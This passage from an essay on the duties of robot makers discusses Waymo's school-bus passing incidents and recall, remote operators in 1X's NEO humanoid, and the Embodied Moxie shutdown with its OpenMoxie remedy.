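The later incidents are better evidence of a problem with the remedy. By March 2026 the district had issued 25 tickets, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). NHTSA has since said that most of the incidents it identified happened after Waymo had finished the installation, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Austin had already counted 19 violations by 20 November, so most of the later ones must have happened elsewhere or gone without a ticket. A school district can count violations only on its own streets, and it can't get the full number from the regulator because NHTSA's filing keeps the total confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes. The same article adds that opening a review doesn't mean the agency has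 found the fix inadequate. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, but that period includes the summer holidays, and a car can pass a bus without getting a ticket.

At least one later incident had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car stopped correctly for a school bus and asked a remote worker whether the bus had active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US transport accident investigator. Correcting the car's own reasoning could not have prevented this. Training the car on the worker's answer might even be harmful, since it would teach the car that a school bus with flashing lights has no active signals. When a complaint recurs, the maker has to investigate it again, because the same symptom may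 have a new cause.

The hardest decision was whether to stop driving while the problem remained. The district wanted Waymo off the roads from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon. Four days later, a federal official asked whether Waymo had stopped or planned to, and whether it would file a recall (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo refused to suspend service and said it believed its fixes were sufficient (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

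Waymo had a serious argument for refusing to pause. In Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, the company said its cars have twelve times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do. If that is right, a pause that moved passengers into human-driven cars could have made the streets more dangerous overall. Human drivers also pass Austin's school buses illegally a little over 7,000 times a year. On 12 January, five other vehicles passed the same bus that the Waymo passed.

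Travis Pickford of the school district's police told The Texas Tribune that a person who gets a ticket tends not to repeat the violation, but "the Waymos were not learning". Every car in the fleet had the same fault, and only Waymo could correct it. Waymo could have kept its cars off streets where school buses stop during the hours the buses run, which would have protected the children with less disruption than a citywide pause. When a report concerns serious harm, the duty to investigate should include reducing the danger in the meantime, unless doing so would put more people at risk.

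Waymo did work with the district on a four-hour test in December. The district lent it a parking lot and seven buses of different makes, and Waymo brought two cars. The district's transport director told Ekbatani that another two or three violations followed. Four hours of testing could help engineers find a fault but was too short to show that the fault had become rare.

The formal recall didn't require Waymo to notify any owners, because Waymo owned all the cars. Parents and bus drivers had more reason to want that notice than an owner would have. A moral duty to explain should therefore extend to anyone who reports a danger or is exposed to it, whether or not they have bought anything.

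### A robot with a person behind it

Remote workers play a larger part in 1X's NEO. In July, Vargas noted in *Home robots can already walk* (2026) that NEO's hands could sense touch and control their force, but that the robot still needed reliable autonomy for everyday chores. By late October, it was on sale and working under the control of an operator in a virtual-reality headset, according to Computerra's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026). Merritt reports in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (2026) that people who rent the robot have to commit to six months.

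There is still little public evidence of how 1X handles individual complaints, how long repairs take or whether the company follows up with the person who reported the problem. But its use of human operators affects what it owes users. When an operator is controlling the robot, a 1X employee sees a dropped glass as it happens, so the company can hardly say that it didn't know, and it can start investigating before the owner reports it.

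When a robot drops a glass, its owner may not know whether the robot's policy or a human operator was in control. She needs to know because the remedies differ. Retraining could help if the policy misjudged the grip, while an operator who misread the camera image may need a clearer view or more practice. If she wants the robot to handle her glasses differently, she also needs to know whether she is teaching a machine or instructing an employee who might not be there tomorrow. A short record in the app of when an operator was in control and what 1X did about each fault would give her most of this information without naming the operator.

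The argument that a buyer is owed only what the company sold is weaker for renters. A customer who commits to six months pays $2,994 for a continuing service, and 1X uses what happens in customers' homes to improve it. If the robot still can't load her dishwasher in the fifth month, 1X should at least tell her, before she decides whether to renew, if it expects to solve the problem. It needn't promise a date, and even saying that it doesn't know would help her more than saying nothing.

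### When the maker closes

A company that has run out of money can't take any of the five steps. Embodied made Moxie, a talking robot for children that cost $799, according to Latin Times (2024). In December 2024, Embodied announced that a funding round had collapsed and the company was closing. Moxie relied on the company's servers for its core functions, so every robot would stop working. Embodied told owners in its *Closing FAQs* that this would probably happen within days. The company would have no support staff and could offer no refunds. If somebody bought the company or its assets, Embodied would try to prioritize refunds for people who had bought a robot in the last 30 days.

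Embodied also pointed out that its terms of service allowed it to end the service at any time without notice. That may have settled the contractual question, but parents still had to explain to their children why the robot no longer spoke. The company supplied a letter to help them. A writer for AppleInsider, who has autistic children, called the shutdown "the death of a friend" for the children who used Moxie. An owner quoted by The Daily Dot complained on TikTok that Embodied was still advertising rentals.

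The closing notice stated that Moxie's functions could not run without the company's servers. Later that month, Embodied announced a plan for OpenMoxie, a program that would run on a computer in the owner's home and take over the servers' work, as AppleInsider reported. According to Six Degrees of Robotics' *What Happens When Robots Die?*, the company offered this only after a significant backlash from users. Their complaints thus led the company to offer what it had said was impossible, although the local version was at first meant to cover only basic functions.

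Embodied told owners about the plan, but they had to act quickly. Its *OpenMoxie Release* instructed them to install a final update before the servers closed, by 30 January 2025 at the latest (the year comes from Robots-Blog's *Open-Source Robot pib wins German Design Award 2025*). That was about seven weeks after the first announcement of the closure. Owners then had to set up the home server themselves, with help from a Reddit forum and a video instead of customer support. According to Six Degrees of Robotics, many owners missed the update. The people least able to follow such instructions were likely to lose their robots even though a remedy existed.

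Larger companies can do better. When Amazon ended service for a version of its wheeled robot Astro, it offered customers a refund of the $2,349.99 price and a $300 credit, according to Popular Science's *‘I love you… goodbye’*. Refunds have also influenced US regulators. Consumer Reports' *Should Humane’s Asset Sale Orphan an IoT Device?* describes cases in which companies cut off access to music and baseball games that customers had bought. The Federal Trade Commission took no legal action, partly because the companies had refunded the customers.

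A start-up that is about to close can't copy Amazon, so it has to prepare while it still has money. Suppose building a local version costs $500,000 and the company expects to sell 20,000 robots. Setting aside $25 from each sale, about 3% of Moxie's price, would pay for it. Six Degrees of Robotics calls for starting *escrow*, in which an outside party holds what is needed to keep a product running and releases it if the maker fails, on the first day. The company could also test the local version every year, so owners wouldn't have to rely on a program written in the company's last weeks.

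Keeping every function working could be the wrong aim for a robot with strong arms. Embodied offered OpenMoxie without maintenance or any assurance that it met legal requirements. That risk is tolerable for a robot that mostly talks, but a humanoid under the same arrangement could keep lifting and carrying with nobody left to repair a dangerous fault. Its maker might instead leave owners with a final, tested software version that makes the robot move slowly and prevents it from carrying heavy loads.

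A maker should also tell buyers before the sale what will stop working if its servers shut down. Embodied's customers might still have bought Moxie if they had known, but some would surely have hesitated to give a child a $799 companion that depended on the company's next funding round.
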